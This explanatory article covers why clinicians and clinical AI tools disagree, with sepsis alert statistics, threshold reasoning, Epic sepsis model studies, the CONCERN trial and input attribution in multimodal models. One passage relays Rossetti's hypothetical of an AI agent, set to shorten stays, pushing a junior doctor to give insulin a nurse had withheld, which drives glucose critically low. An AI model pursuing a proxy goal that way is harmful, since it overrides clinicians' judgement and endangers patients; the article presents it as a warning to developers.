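# Disagreement between clinicians and AI decision support systems

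## Clinical AI tools and what counts as a disagreement

Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors, nurses and other clinicians information about a particular patient when they are making a decision. Hospitals have used simple forms for decades, such as pop-ups that warn of a drug allergy. AI tools are a newer form that derives its rules from the records or images of past patients and returns a finding, a risk score or a recommendation for each new patient. Clinicians often reach a different conclusion from the tool, and it can be hard to find out which is right.

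Adam Hart, a nurse for 14 years at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, described one such disagreement in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. A few years ago, he was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an older woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's computer system flashed an alert for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill quickly without treatment. Following protocol, the charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to put the woman in a room at once, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Patients who depend on dialysis have failing kidneys and trouble getting rid of extra fluid, which can collect in the lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who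 overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is Hart's own account. A hospital spokesperson told the magazine that the hospital could not comment on a specific case, and called AI one of many tools that support its staff's judgement without replacing it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms, lists the event as *Incident 1374* (2026), but the entry relies on that one article and gives neither the tool's maker nor the date of the event. The article does not establish whether the woman had sepsis, and because she never received the fluids, their effect on her is unknown. Hart's reasoning is ordinary medicine, though doctors sometimes give fluids to dialysis patients with sepsis, in smaller amounts or under closer watch.

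### Four kinds of tool

Image readers analyze a picture, such as a chest X-ray, a mammogram, a CT scan of the head or a slide of tissue. They produce a mark around a suspicious spot, a probability that disease is present, or a flag that moves the scan to the front of the radiologist's queue. The California Hospital Association's *artificial intelligence key messages* lists stroke triage and cancer screening among hospital AI tools, and much of that work is on images. UC Davis Health's public page *artificial intelligence* gives imaging as its first example of adopted AI. Disagreement is simplest here because the radiologist looks at the same picture and gives the same kind of answer.

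A risk score uses entries from the patient's electronic record (age, diagnoses, laboratory values, heart rate, current drugs) to estimate the chance of an event such as sepsis, cardiac arrest or a return to hospital within a month. An early-warning alert displays a message on somebody's screen when the risk score passes a set level. The University of Kansas Health System has used AI since 2013, beginning with a model to catch emergencies early, according to *Doctors are embracing AI in Kansas City hospitals* (2026), a report by the public radio station KCUR. Hospitals across the United States adopted a sepsis model sold by Epic, a company that makes electronic record systems, but Scientific American reports that later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than its marketing had claimed. Epic replies that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with the model, and that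 a second version performs better.

Treatment recommenders go a step further and use symptoms, history and test results to recommend an action, such as a drug and its dose, a test or a referral. Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles, uses a tool from the company K Health in its virtual urgent care, where its investigators have compared the quality of AI and physician treatment recommendations. Such a recommendation involves a judgement about which harms are worth risking, whether or not the developers made it deliberately.

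Conversational assistants run on language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. They take what the clinician types, sometimes together with the patient's record, and answer in prose. In May, Cedars-Sinai (2026) announced that its clinicians have access to OpenEvidence, a reference assistant that combines published medical evidence with information from the patient's record. Stanford Medicine has introduced ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's chart. In a testimonial, one physician there credited it with finding critical information buried in a cancer patient's records, which helped a team that included six pathologists reach a firm diagnosis. Prose answers are hard to score systematically, because a single reply can contain the right diagnosis and the wrong dose, and a second clinician who words the question differently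 may get a different reply.

Estimates of how many clinicians use such tools depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports surveys that the polling company Gallup and the health-policy group West Health released in November. Of 1,007 clinicians, 89% had used AI for work in the past year, but only 20% had received formal training in it. However, "AI for work" includes a lot of paperwork. Among primary care doctors, 78% used AI to look up medications, 76% to look up symptoms or conditions, 53% to review a patient's test results or images, and 50% to write notes.

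Physicians report using decision support far less when they are asked about it by name. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 81% of physicians reported using AI in their practice or being aware of it there, but only 17% used it for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, and a doctor who asks a chatbot about an odd laboratory value may well not think of that as assistive diagnosis.

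### Disagreement and override

A disagreement exists when the tool's output differs from the judgement the clinician holds or would have formed alone. An override is a final decision that departs from the tool's output, made by a clinician who has seen that output. Either can happen without the other.

If Hart had given in and started the fluids, he would still have disagreed, but the hospital's records would have shown a nurse following protocol. Similarly, a radiologist who would have called a scan normal might see the tool's mark and report a nodule, so the initial disagreement is never recorded. Experimenters catch such cases by recording the clinician's opinion before showing the tool's output, a step that ordinary hospital work seldom includes.

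Clinicians sometimes dismiss alerts they agree with. A nurse may dismiss a sepsis alert because the team started antibiotics an hour ago, or because the patient has declined further treatment. A hospital's count of dismissed alerts therefore includes some cases of agreement. It also leaves out disagreements in which a clinician suspected sepsis but the tool raised no alert.

Clinicians can disagree with an AI tool's output only if it contains a definite claim, and some outputs barely contain one. In 2023 UC Davis Health tried the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing in bone marrow transplant patients. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative, told Scientific American that its notifications flagged changes in vital signs without giving specifics. A nurse would struggle to call such a notification false, even if she found it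 useless. The hospital decided not to adopt the device, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over the existing monitors.

Whether anyone overrode the AI tool in Hart's case depends on whether its output included the treatment protocol. The alert concerned a diagnosis, sepsis, and the fluids came from the protocol that the hospital had tied to the alert. Nothing in Hart's account suggests that he doubted the diagnosis; he objected to the treatment for this patient. The physician's order for dopamine contradicted the protocol, but not the message "this patient may have sepsis". The magazine treats the episode as the rejection of a "digital verdict", which fits better if the protocol counts as part of the output.

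The two kinds of disagreement call for different evidence. Whether a patient has sepsis is a question of fact that a later test or chart review can often settle. Whether she should have fluids also depends on her kidneys, the alternatives, how much risk she would accept and what she wants from treatment. Two people can agree on every fact about her and still choose differently. Her outcome shows only how she did on the treatment she received, so comparing treatments takes many similar patients, ideally in a randomised trial.

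Hospitals generally promise that a clinician has the last word. UC Davis Health tells the public that doctors and their patients make the final decision. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) notes that California has now passed a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI. Patients seem to want the same. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that over half of American adults would accept AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment if a clinician can review and override them. Thompson puts the share at 56%, compared with 9% who would want the decisions made without a doctor's review. Some newer systems act without waiting for a clinician. A pilot in Utah, for example, renews prescriptions through a chatbot, despite objections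 from physician associations. When no clinician makes the decision, it can only be corrected afterwards, which is not an override in the sense above.

### How often an alert is right

Imagine that a hospital runs a sepsis tool on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have sepsis. The figures are for illustration.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that the tool flags. If 50 of 1,000 patients have the condition and sensitivity is 80%, the tool flags 40 of them and misses 10. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition that the tool does not flag. If it is 85%, the tool does not flag about 808 of the other 950 patients and wrongly flags about 142.

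| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 142 | 182 |
| No alert | 10 | 808 | 818 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct: 40 out of 182, or 22%. Nearly four alerts in five are false, though 80% and 85% both sound respectable. The cause is the size of the two groups. Fifteen per cent of a large number of healthy patients comes to far more people than eighty per cent of a small number of sick ones. Writing *p* for the share of patients who have the condition, the general formula is:

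positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

A sepsis tool might flag 182 patients, of whom 40 have sepsis. A clinician who checks each patient, dismisses the 142 false alerts and acts on the other 40 has overridden 78% of the alerts without making a mistake. A colleague who dismisses all 182 without looking is right 78% of the time, but leaves 40 people with sepsis untreated. A high override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a clinician is careful or careless.

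Alerts are informative even when most of them are false. Before the tool ran, each patient had a 5% chance of sepsis; an alert raises that to 22%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 1%. Staff have to examine four or five flagged patients for every real case, which is reasonable if each examination takes two minutes. That ratio is much harder to justify if each alert triggers a course of intravenous fluids, because about 142 people without sepsis would then receive them. An alert can therefore justify an examination without coming close to justifying treatment, and a protocol that ties treatment directly to the alert ignores this difference.

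The numbers also depend on the alert threshold, the score above which the tool raises an alert. If the hospital sets a higher threshold, so that sensitivity drops to 60% and specificity rises to 95%, the tool gives about 78 alerts, of which 30 (39%) are right. Staff get about 95 fewer false alarms, but the tool misses 20 patients instead of 10. The choice of threshold depends on how many needless checks are acceptable to avoid missing one case, and someone made that choice before the patient arrived. A nurse who keeps dismissing alerts may disagree only with the threshold, not with the scores.

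The share of alerts that are correct depends just as much on how common the condition is. With the original threshold, about half the alerts would be correct on a ward where 16% of patients have sepsis, but only 5% would be correct where 1% have it. These figures assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from ward to ward, which in practice they often do not. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. That is his impression from the bedside, not a count, and Kaiser Permanente says that it tests its systems rigorously and monitors them continuously. If he is right, the figure alone does not show that the tool is bad, because the illustrative tool above would produce a larger share of false alerts on most wards.

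All of these measures require knowing which patients had sepsis. The test, follow-up or expert panel used to decide this is called the reference standard. For a broken bone, it may be a better scan. Sepsis has no single confirming test, so researchers usually apply a written definition to the chart or ask experts to review it. Changing the definition can change both the number of cases and the tool's measured sensitivity. If an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient recovers before meeting the definition, a useful alert is counted as false. If the standard is the treating doctor's final diagnosis, an alert may be counted as false because the doctor who dismissed it did not diagnose sepsis.

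## How clinicians and AI tools come to rely on different evidence

A clinician and an AI tool can disagree about a patient for several reasons. Either may have information the other lacks. The tool's developers may have trained it on different kinds of patients, or on a definition of the disease that doctors don't use at the bedside. The clinician may accept the tool's estimate of the risk but think the risk is too low to act on. The tool may also predict a different outcome from the one the clinician is concerned with, or the same outcome over a different period. More information can settle only some of these disagreements.

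### Different inputs

The BioButton sensor at UC Davis Health tracked only heart rate, temperature and breathing. Hospital leaders told nurses that it could help detect haemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in the brain) early in the bone marrow transplant patients who wore it, who are at particular risk. The nurse Melissa Beebe disputed this in an interview with Scientific American, saying that those three measurements change late in such a stroke. The earlier signs are difficulty waking, slurred speech and loss of balance. A nurse can notice these by talking to the patient and watching them stand up, but the sensor doesn't measure them.

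The hospital dropped the device after about a year, saying that it had no clear advantage over the existing monitors. Beebe says that nurses caught problems in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. The hospital's statement compares the device only with the monitors, so it neither confirms nor denies her claim. Neither side gave figures.

Tools that draw on the whole electronic record have much more information, but they still have gaps. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, said the record leaves out how patients answer questions and how they walk, for example. Other facts belong in the record but are missing from it. A patient who has seldom seen a doctor may take a blood thinner that isn't in any hospital's files, and the emergency physician learns of it only by asking.

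Software can check more patients' records more often than staff can. The current version of Epic's sepsis model recalculates a score every 15 minutes for every patient in the emergency department or on a ward (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The score may well make a slow overnight drift in laboratory values clearer than it would be to staff who each saw the patient for a few minutes.

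### Different training patients and labels

Developers fit a model to data from past patients, who may differ from the patient being treated. Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from the pooled records of three unnamed health care organisations. Researchers later tested that version on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. It did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. One explanation the researchers offered is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. An experienced cancer nurse has seen hundreds of such patients, and may reasonably trust the model less on her own ward than a colleague elsewhere does.

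In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. They measured its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Even after local tuning, the model still did worse where sepsis was more common. Its AUROC was 0.82 at the University of Michigan and 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, where 6% and 7% of patients had sepsis, and 0.90 and 0.92 at the two systems where sepsis was rarer.

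A label is the answer that developers attach to each past patient so that the model can learn to predict it. Many sepsis models use a definition called Sepsis-3, which requires signs of failing organs together with a suspected infection. Researchers using old records cannot observe suspicion, so they infer it when a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics within a set number of hours. Patients whose sepsis nobody suspected are therefore labeled as not having it, and the model learns partly to predict when clinicians suspect sepsis.

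The label also sets when sepsis begins, and clinicians would often start treatment sooner, so even a model that predicts its label perfectly can prompt treatment later than a good doctor would. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues gave 153 clinicians at three medical centers written versions of eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case in a survey than during a shift. Hospital records show a gap in the same direction, though it is typically smaller. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), by Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, found that at the University of Michigan the median antibiotic order came 55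 minutes before the patient met the study's definition of sepsis. In a quarter of cases, the order came more than 11 hours before.

### Different thresholds

Suppose that a clinician and a tool agree exactly on the probability *p* that a patient has a disease. Treating everyone with that probability means treating some people who don't have it, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false positive. Treating nobody means missing some people who do, at an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a false negative. Acting is the better choice when the second cost is larger than the first, which works out as:

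act if *p* > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

A hospital that thinks a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm should treat patients whose risk is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A clinician who thinks it is only two and a third times as bad should treat above 30%. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm of treating a patient whose risk is 20% is 0.8 for both. The expected harm of waiting is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 by the hospital's weighting and about 0.47 by the clinician's. A tool that uses the hospital's threshold therefore recommends treatment while the clinician decides to wait, even though they share all the evidence. Looking at the chart again would not settle the disagreement, but a new test could if it moved the risk to 5% or 50%, because both thresholds would then give the same answer.

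The harm from a false positive or a missed case depends on the patient and on the action taken. A false positive does little harm if acting on it means another blood test, but it can do serious harm if it means intravenous fluids for someone on dialysis, so a single threshold for a whole hospital will be wrong for some of its patients. The University of Michigan hospital's operations committee set the alert level of Epic's first sepsis model at a score of six, within Epic's suggested range of five to eight. The formula for setting a threshold also needs a true probability, and a score of six out of 100 does not mean a 6% risk. The same score can also mean different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version, Wong and colleagues had to set the level at 14 in Michigan and at 37 in Emory Healthcare's hospitals in Atlanta.

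Clinicians rarely state their thresholds, but records of their decisions can show roughly where they lie. In *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), Alur, Laine and colleagues examined such records for acute bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Emergency physicians deciding whether to admit these patients can consult the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a total of 0 to 23 points based on factors such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and fainting. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The score is a simple sum, not a product of machine learning, but physicians' decisions can be compared with it in the same way.

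The sample was 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals in one academic health system between 2014 and 2018. About 42% turned out to need admission, meaning they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and were admitted within 30 days.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' own decisions | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
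| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

The physicians score poorly on accuracy, which counts a needless night in hospital and a missed bleed as equally serious errors, though no emergency physician believes they are. Out of 1,000 such patients, the physicians would wrongly send home about 4 and needlessly admit about 440. The most accurate rule would wrongly send home about 113 and needlessly admit about 93. The physicians do better than this rule if a missed case is more than about three times as bad as a needless admission, and most people would put the ratio far higher. Much of the apparent disagreement between these doctors and the most accurate rule is therefore about how serious each kind of error is. The physicians compare less well with the guideline rule, which admits fewer patients and misses hardly any more cases.

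### Different goals and time horizons

In her slides *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (2026), Sarah Rossetti, a nurse and informatics researcher at Columbia University, gives an example of what happens when software and a nurse have different goals. A patient is due insulin with a meal, but the meal is late. Insulin without food can push blood sugar dangerously low, so the nurse holds the dose and gives the patient crackers. An AI agent, software that acts without waiting for a request, is assigned to shorten hospital stays. The record contains a protocol and a missing dose, so the agent urges a junior doctor to give the insulin. The doctor does, and the patient's glucose falls to a critical level.

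The case is hypothetical, and Rossetti does not estimate how often similar cases occur. The harm has two separate causes. The first is the goal, because length of stay is at best a rough measure of what is good for the patient. The second is the assumption that a gap in the record means the nurse forgot something. Rossetti warns developers against that assumption because nurses sometimes omit a dose to prevent harm. Fixing only the goal would leave an agent that keeps reminding doctors about doses that nurses withheld on purpose.

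Even when clinicians and AI tools have the same goal, they may be judging different periods. A nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert usually means that the patient doesn't have sepsis now, but the score may cover the rest of the stay. Wong and colleagues counted how often sepsis followed a score above the alert level over different periods. At Michigan, it followed within four hours for 2% of such scores, within 12 hours for 3%, and at some point in the stay for 13%. A nurse who checks the patient and finds no sepsis will therefore nearly always be right about the next four hours, but her judgment doesn't cover later days. A hospital that doesn't tell staff which period an alert covers can expect many disagreements in which both sides are right.

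### When the tool's evidence comes from the clinicians

In practice, clinicians and AI tools rely on some of the same evidence, because much of the data that hospital software uses reflects what clinicians thought and did. The CONCERN early-warning system, developed by Rossetti and her colleagues, uses such data deliberately. Nurses write down their worries about patients, but *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, which sets out the idea behind the system, notes that other staff rarely look at these entries. Worried nurses also take vital signs more often than the schedule requires, or in the middle of the night when they would normally let the patient sleep, and they give more of the drugs prescribed for use as needed. CONCERN's model turns such patterns into an hourly rating of low, medium or high risk. The whole team can open the rating in the record, and it doesn't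 interrupt anyone.

The developers tested it in a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole hospital units rather than single patients to one arm or the other. *Nature Medicine* published the results in April 2025. The trial ran from October 2020 to October 2022 in 74 units of four hospitals, half of them with CONCERN and half with usual care, and included 60,893 patients. It left out patients in palliative care and those with orders against resuscitation. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in the CONCERN units and 0.95% in the others, which NEJM Journal Watch translates into one death avoided for every 250 patients. Rossetti reports a 35.6% lower risk of death, a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis and a stay more than half a day shorter. (The raw rates differ by 42%; the smaller figure presumably allows for differences between the units.)

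This is strong evidence by the standards of hospital AI, where randomised trials that measure deaths are rare. But it is only one trial, and Rossetti discloses that she is a named inventor on a patent application for the technology. Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for the digest JournalFeed, thought hospitals should add intensive care beds before adopting such a system, since earlier warnings lead to earlier transfers. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, pointed out in UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* that charting habits vary between units and between nurses on the same unit. A nurse on a hectic shift may take vital signs on time but enter them hours later. Gleason also wondered whether the system encourages nurses to show their worry through charting, which would change the model's input.

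Clinicians' behaviour can also influence a model unintentionally. The first version of Epic's sepsis model included antibiotic orders among its predictors. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the score rises after they already suspect one. To measure how much this mattered, Kamran and colleagues evaluated the model on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They did this three times, each time excluding more of the later predictions. In the last round, they kept only predictions made before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, treating any of these as a sign that someone suspected sepsis.

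| Predictions included | AUROC | Share of alerts correct | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before the first order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, the model does no better than chance, because 5% of its alerts were correct and 5% of all the patients had sepsis.

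The reliance of Epic's model on clinicians' suspicion explains only part of the drop in its AUROC. Less information of any kind is available early in a stay. Typical sepsis patients had 22 orders on record at the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, and 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that used vital signs, demographics, nursing scores and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that it depended on the orders as well. The study's method may also slightly understate the accuracy of Epic's model. It used each patient's highest score so far, and patients who never prompted an order kept receiving scores until discharge, which gave them more chances of a high one.

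These results describe the old version. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues applied a similar check to the second version, and its accuracy fell very little. Its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90 before clinicians' first orders, and its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the site. This is a large improvement, so the 2024 result is not fair evidence against the current product. However, more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025. The new version also gives no usable score in the first hour until a blood count is available. This excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases from the study, and staff have to recognise those patients without the tool.

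If a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics and a sepsis alert then appears, she may take it as a second opinion supporting her judgment, when the software has only detected her own orders. The same problem can arise with a CONCERN rating, depending on who reads it. A high rating is new information to a physician elsewhere in the hospital, but it doesn't independently confirm the judgment of the nurse whose charting produced it.

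### Testing whether clinicians know something the tool does not

Clinicians often defend an override by saying that they had information the computer didn't. Comparing their accuracy with the computer's won't show whether this is true, because a person can have extra information and still use it badly. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome *Y* that depends on two variables, *X* and *U*, plus noise. The algorithm uses *X* precisely but has no access to *U*, while the expert sees both but notes only whether each is above or below average. The algorithm can easily make better predictions, even though the expert knows something about *U* that no algorithm restricted to *X* could learn.

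Their test avoids the problem by comparing patients who look identical to the algorithm. Suppose two patients have the same values on all nine characteristics behind the Glasgow-Blatchford score. The physician admitted one, who went on to need an urgent procedure, and sent home the other, who was fine. Swapping the two decisions would make both wrong. One such pair could be luck, but if physicians knew nothing useful beyond the nine characteristics, swapping would make decisions better about as often as worse. The hypothesis under test is that the physician's decision and the patient's outcome are independent once the nine characteristics are fixed. The researchers choose a number of pairs, and the procedure selects that many, matched as closely as possible. It then swaps the decisions at random within pairs, repeats this 1,000 times, and counts how often the shuffled decisions do as well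 as the real ones.

In 1,000 pairs of identical patients, swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair would have made the decisions worse in 42 pairs and better in 2. It made no difference in the other 956, because both patients got the same decision or had the same outcome. If the physicians had no extra information, a swap in each of the 44 remaining pairs would have been equally likely to help or hurt, and a split of 42 to 2 would be close to impossible. The physicians therefore knew something that the score left out, even though their decisions were less accurate overall than the guideline rule.

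One serious objection is that admission might produce some of the outcomes that appear to justify it. Most of the patients counted as needing admission qualified because they had an urgent procedure in hospital, and patients are more likely to have one if they are admitted. Alur and colleagues reply that a gastrointestinal specialist, not the emergency physician, decides on the procedure, and that their data include patients who were sent home and had to come back. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and they list the effect of decisions on outcomes among the limitations of their method.

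The result also applies only to the nine characteristics. A model with access to the full record might have all the information the physicians were using, and the test cannot identify what that information was. Blood thinners are an obvious candidate, since they make severe bleeding more likely and the score does not include them. Adding them to the list and repeating the test would show how much of the physicians' advantage they explain, at least for patients whose records list their medicines.

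## How a multimodal model weighs its inputs

A physician who disagrees with the Glasgow-Blatchford score can see how many of its points came from blood pressure and how many from haemoglobin. Many newer tools are multimodal models, which take several kinds of input, such as an X-ray, laboratory values and a written history, and return one answer. A physician who disagrees with one needs to know which input most affected the answer. If it was the X-ray, she can look at the film again. If it was the patient's age and history, which she has already considered, the answer adds little. For most of these models, even the developers can only estimate how much each input contributed.

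### Turning inputs into numbers and joining them

A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of brightness values. A network called an encoder converts the grid into a shorter list of numbers that describes the patterns in it. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) shrank each hip X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels. They used an encoder trained on everyday photographs to turn it into 2,048 numbers, then compressed those to ten.

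Data from patient records need less work. Developers rescale ages and laboratory values, and turn yes-or-no facts, such as a recent fall, into 1 or 0. They also have to handle missing values. Badgeley and colleagues filled in most missing measurements with the median, so a patient with an unknown value looked like a typical one. For text, the software splits sentences into words or parts of words and gives each a list of numbers. A language network then adjusts each list to fit the surrounding words, so "discharge" from a wound and "discharge" from hospital get different numbers.

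Developers can join the inputs at three stages:

- Early joining puts the inputs side by side before much processing, and one network handles them all from the start. It can find any pattern that spans the inputs, but it needs many patients with complete data, and the 89,401 pixels of a small X-ray can swamp a dozen laboratory values.
- Midway joining gives each input its own encoder and trains further layers on the encoders' combined output. Most vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, work roughly like this. An encoder turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, and the language network processes them in one sequence with the words.
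- Late joining uses a complete model for each input and combines their finished scores with a simple rule, such as a weighted sum. It still works when one input is missing, but it cannot learn that a finding on the film means something different in a different patient.

### Contributions in a weighted sum

Late joining with a weighted sum makes each input's contribution easy to calculate. Suppose that a tool estimates the chance of pneumonia from an image score and a record score:

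log-odds = −2 + 2 × image score + 1 × record score

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of disease, so *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). A patient with an image score of 1.5 and a record score of 0 has log-odds of −2 + 3 + 0 = 1, or a probability of 73%. A patient with an image score of 0 and a record score of 3 has log-odds of −2 + 0 + 3 = 1, and therefore the same probability.

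The model gives the two patients the same probability based on opposite evidence. If both scores were zero, the probability would be 12%. The film accounts for the entire rise above 12% in one patient, and the record accounts for it in the other.

A physician who has examined both patients should therefore respond differently to each. If she recognises the shadow on the film of the patient with the high image score as an old scar, the image score no longer counts and the estimate falls back to 12%. The same discovery about the other patient's film would not change that patient's estimate, because the film added nothing to it. For that patient, she should check the record. If the record scored high because of a fever and a raised white cell count, and she has just found a urinary infection that explains both, she has good reason to override the tool.

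Even in a weighted sum, the weights alone can mislead because the inputs may be scored on different scales. If the image has a weight of 2 and the record a weight of 1, the record can still affect the result more if its scores range from 0 to 10 and image scores only from 0 to 1. Each input's contribution must also be measured against a reference point, such as the typical patient. If that patient has a record score of 1, a score of 0 is evidence against pneumonia because it lowers the log-odds by 1 in comparison.

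### Why a network's weights are harder to read

Inputs can also change each other's meaning. A faint line on a hip X-ray is more likely to be a fracture in an 85-year-old who has just fallen than in a healthy student. A model can represent this with a product:

log-odds = −2 + 2 × image score + 1 × record score + 1 × image score × record score

For a patient who scores 1 on both, the log-odds are −2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 2, a probability of 88%. Without the product term, they would be 1, a probability of 73%. The extra unit arises only because both scores are high, and the formula does not assign it to either the image or the record. A neural network that joins its inputs early or midway contains a very large number of such effects across its layers, so the influence of the image differs from patient to patient and no single weight describes it.

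Many of these networks calculate something that looks like a share for each input. A mechanism called attention gives every word and image patch a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted average of their contents. Developers can display the weights as a heat map over the image. But the weights don't measure how much each input contributes, because that also depends on its content. An image patch with a weight of 0.9 and a content of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the average, while a word with a weight of 0.1 and a content of 5 adds 0.5. Earlier layers have also mixed the inputs, so the numbers at a word's position may already include information from the image. Later layers can then discard what attention passed on, or use it as evidence against a diagnosis.

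### Measuring each input's contribution

The simplest way to test how much a model relies on an input is to remove it and measure how much the output changes. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Phyllodes Tumor Classification from Ultrasound and Clinical Data* (2025) applied this test to a model for a rare breast tumour that resembles a harmless lump on ultrasound. The researchers set either the image or the clinical data to zero, measured the change in the predicted probability of malignancy, and rescaled the two changes to add up to 100%. The image's share was 63% and the clinical data's was 37%. These shares reflect only the size of each change, not whether the input raised or lowered the probability. Zero may also be a value that did not occur in training, in which case part of the change is a response to unfamiliar data.

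Removing an input also gives a wrong measure of its contribution when inputs interact or overlap. In the formula with the product, removing the image lowers the log-odds from 2 to −1, and removing the record lowers them from 2 to 0. The two losses add up to 5, although the inputs together raised the log-odds by only 4. When inputs overlap, the losses add up to too little, because each input can stand in for the other. For example, *Multimodal AI predicts clinical outcomes of drug combinations from preclinical data* (2025) reports that data on how drugs affect living cells raised a measure of accuracy by 0.014 when the model otherwise had only the drugs' chemical structures, but by 0.001 when it also had data on biological pathways.

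Researchers often train a separate model for each set of inputs and compare their accuracy. In *Multimodal Fusion for Fine-Grained Classification of Breast Fibroadenoma and Phyllodes Tumors* (2026), accuracy rose from 73.65% with the ultrasound image alone to 78.06% when a written description of the scan and clinical data were added. Such comparisons help developers decide what data to collect, but they don't show which input produced the answer for a particular patient.

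The source of the text also matters in such comparisons. In *Guided Co-Attention with Adaptive Gating for Multimodal Medical Data Fusion* (2026), a model using only chest X-rays was right 70.46% of the time, one using only text 95.26%, and one using both 96.05%. The text was the findings section of the radiologist's report. Because the combined model was given the radiologist's reading of the X-ray, its agreement with that radiologist would not be independent confirmation.

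Shuffling replaces an input with another patient's. Each value stays realistic, but the combination can be impossible, such as a child's record with an old woman's hip. *The Importance of Encoder Choice* (2026) keeps one input fixed and draws the other at random 256 times for each case. If the full model does better, the paper concludes that the inputs interact. That conclusion is too strong, because the weighted sum above has no interaction and would also do worse with shuffled record scores. The gap shows only that the shuffled input matters.

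The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the output among the inputs so that the shares always add up. Write *v*(image) for the model's output when it has only the image, and *v*(none) for its output when it has nothing. With two inputs, the shares are:

image share = ½ × [*v*(image) − *v*(none)] + ½ × [*v*(image, record) − *v*(record)]

record share = ½ × [*v*(record) − *v*(none)] + ½ × [*v*(image, record) − *v*(image)]

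Each input's share is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes last. In the example with the product, *v*(none) = −2, *v*(image) = 0, *v*(record) = −1 and *v*(image, record) = 2. The image's share is ½ × 2 + ½ × 3 = 2.5 and the record's is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5, which add up to the total rise of 4. The method splits the extra unit from the product equally between the two inputs. That is a fair convention, but a doctor who sees "image 2.5" cannot tell that 0.5 of it depended on the record. Someone must also decide what the model receives in place of a missing input, so the problems of zeroing and shuffling remain.

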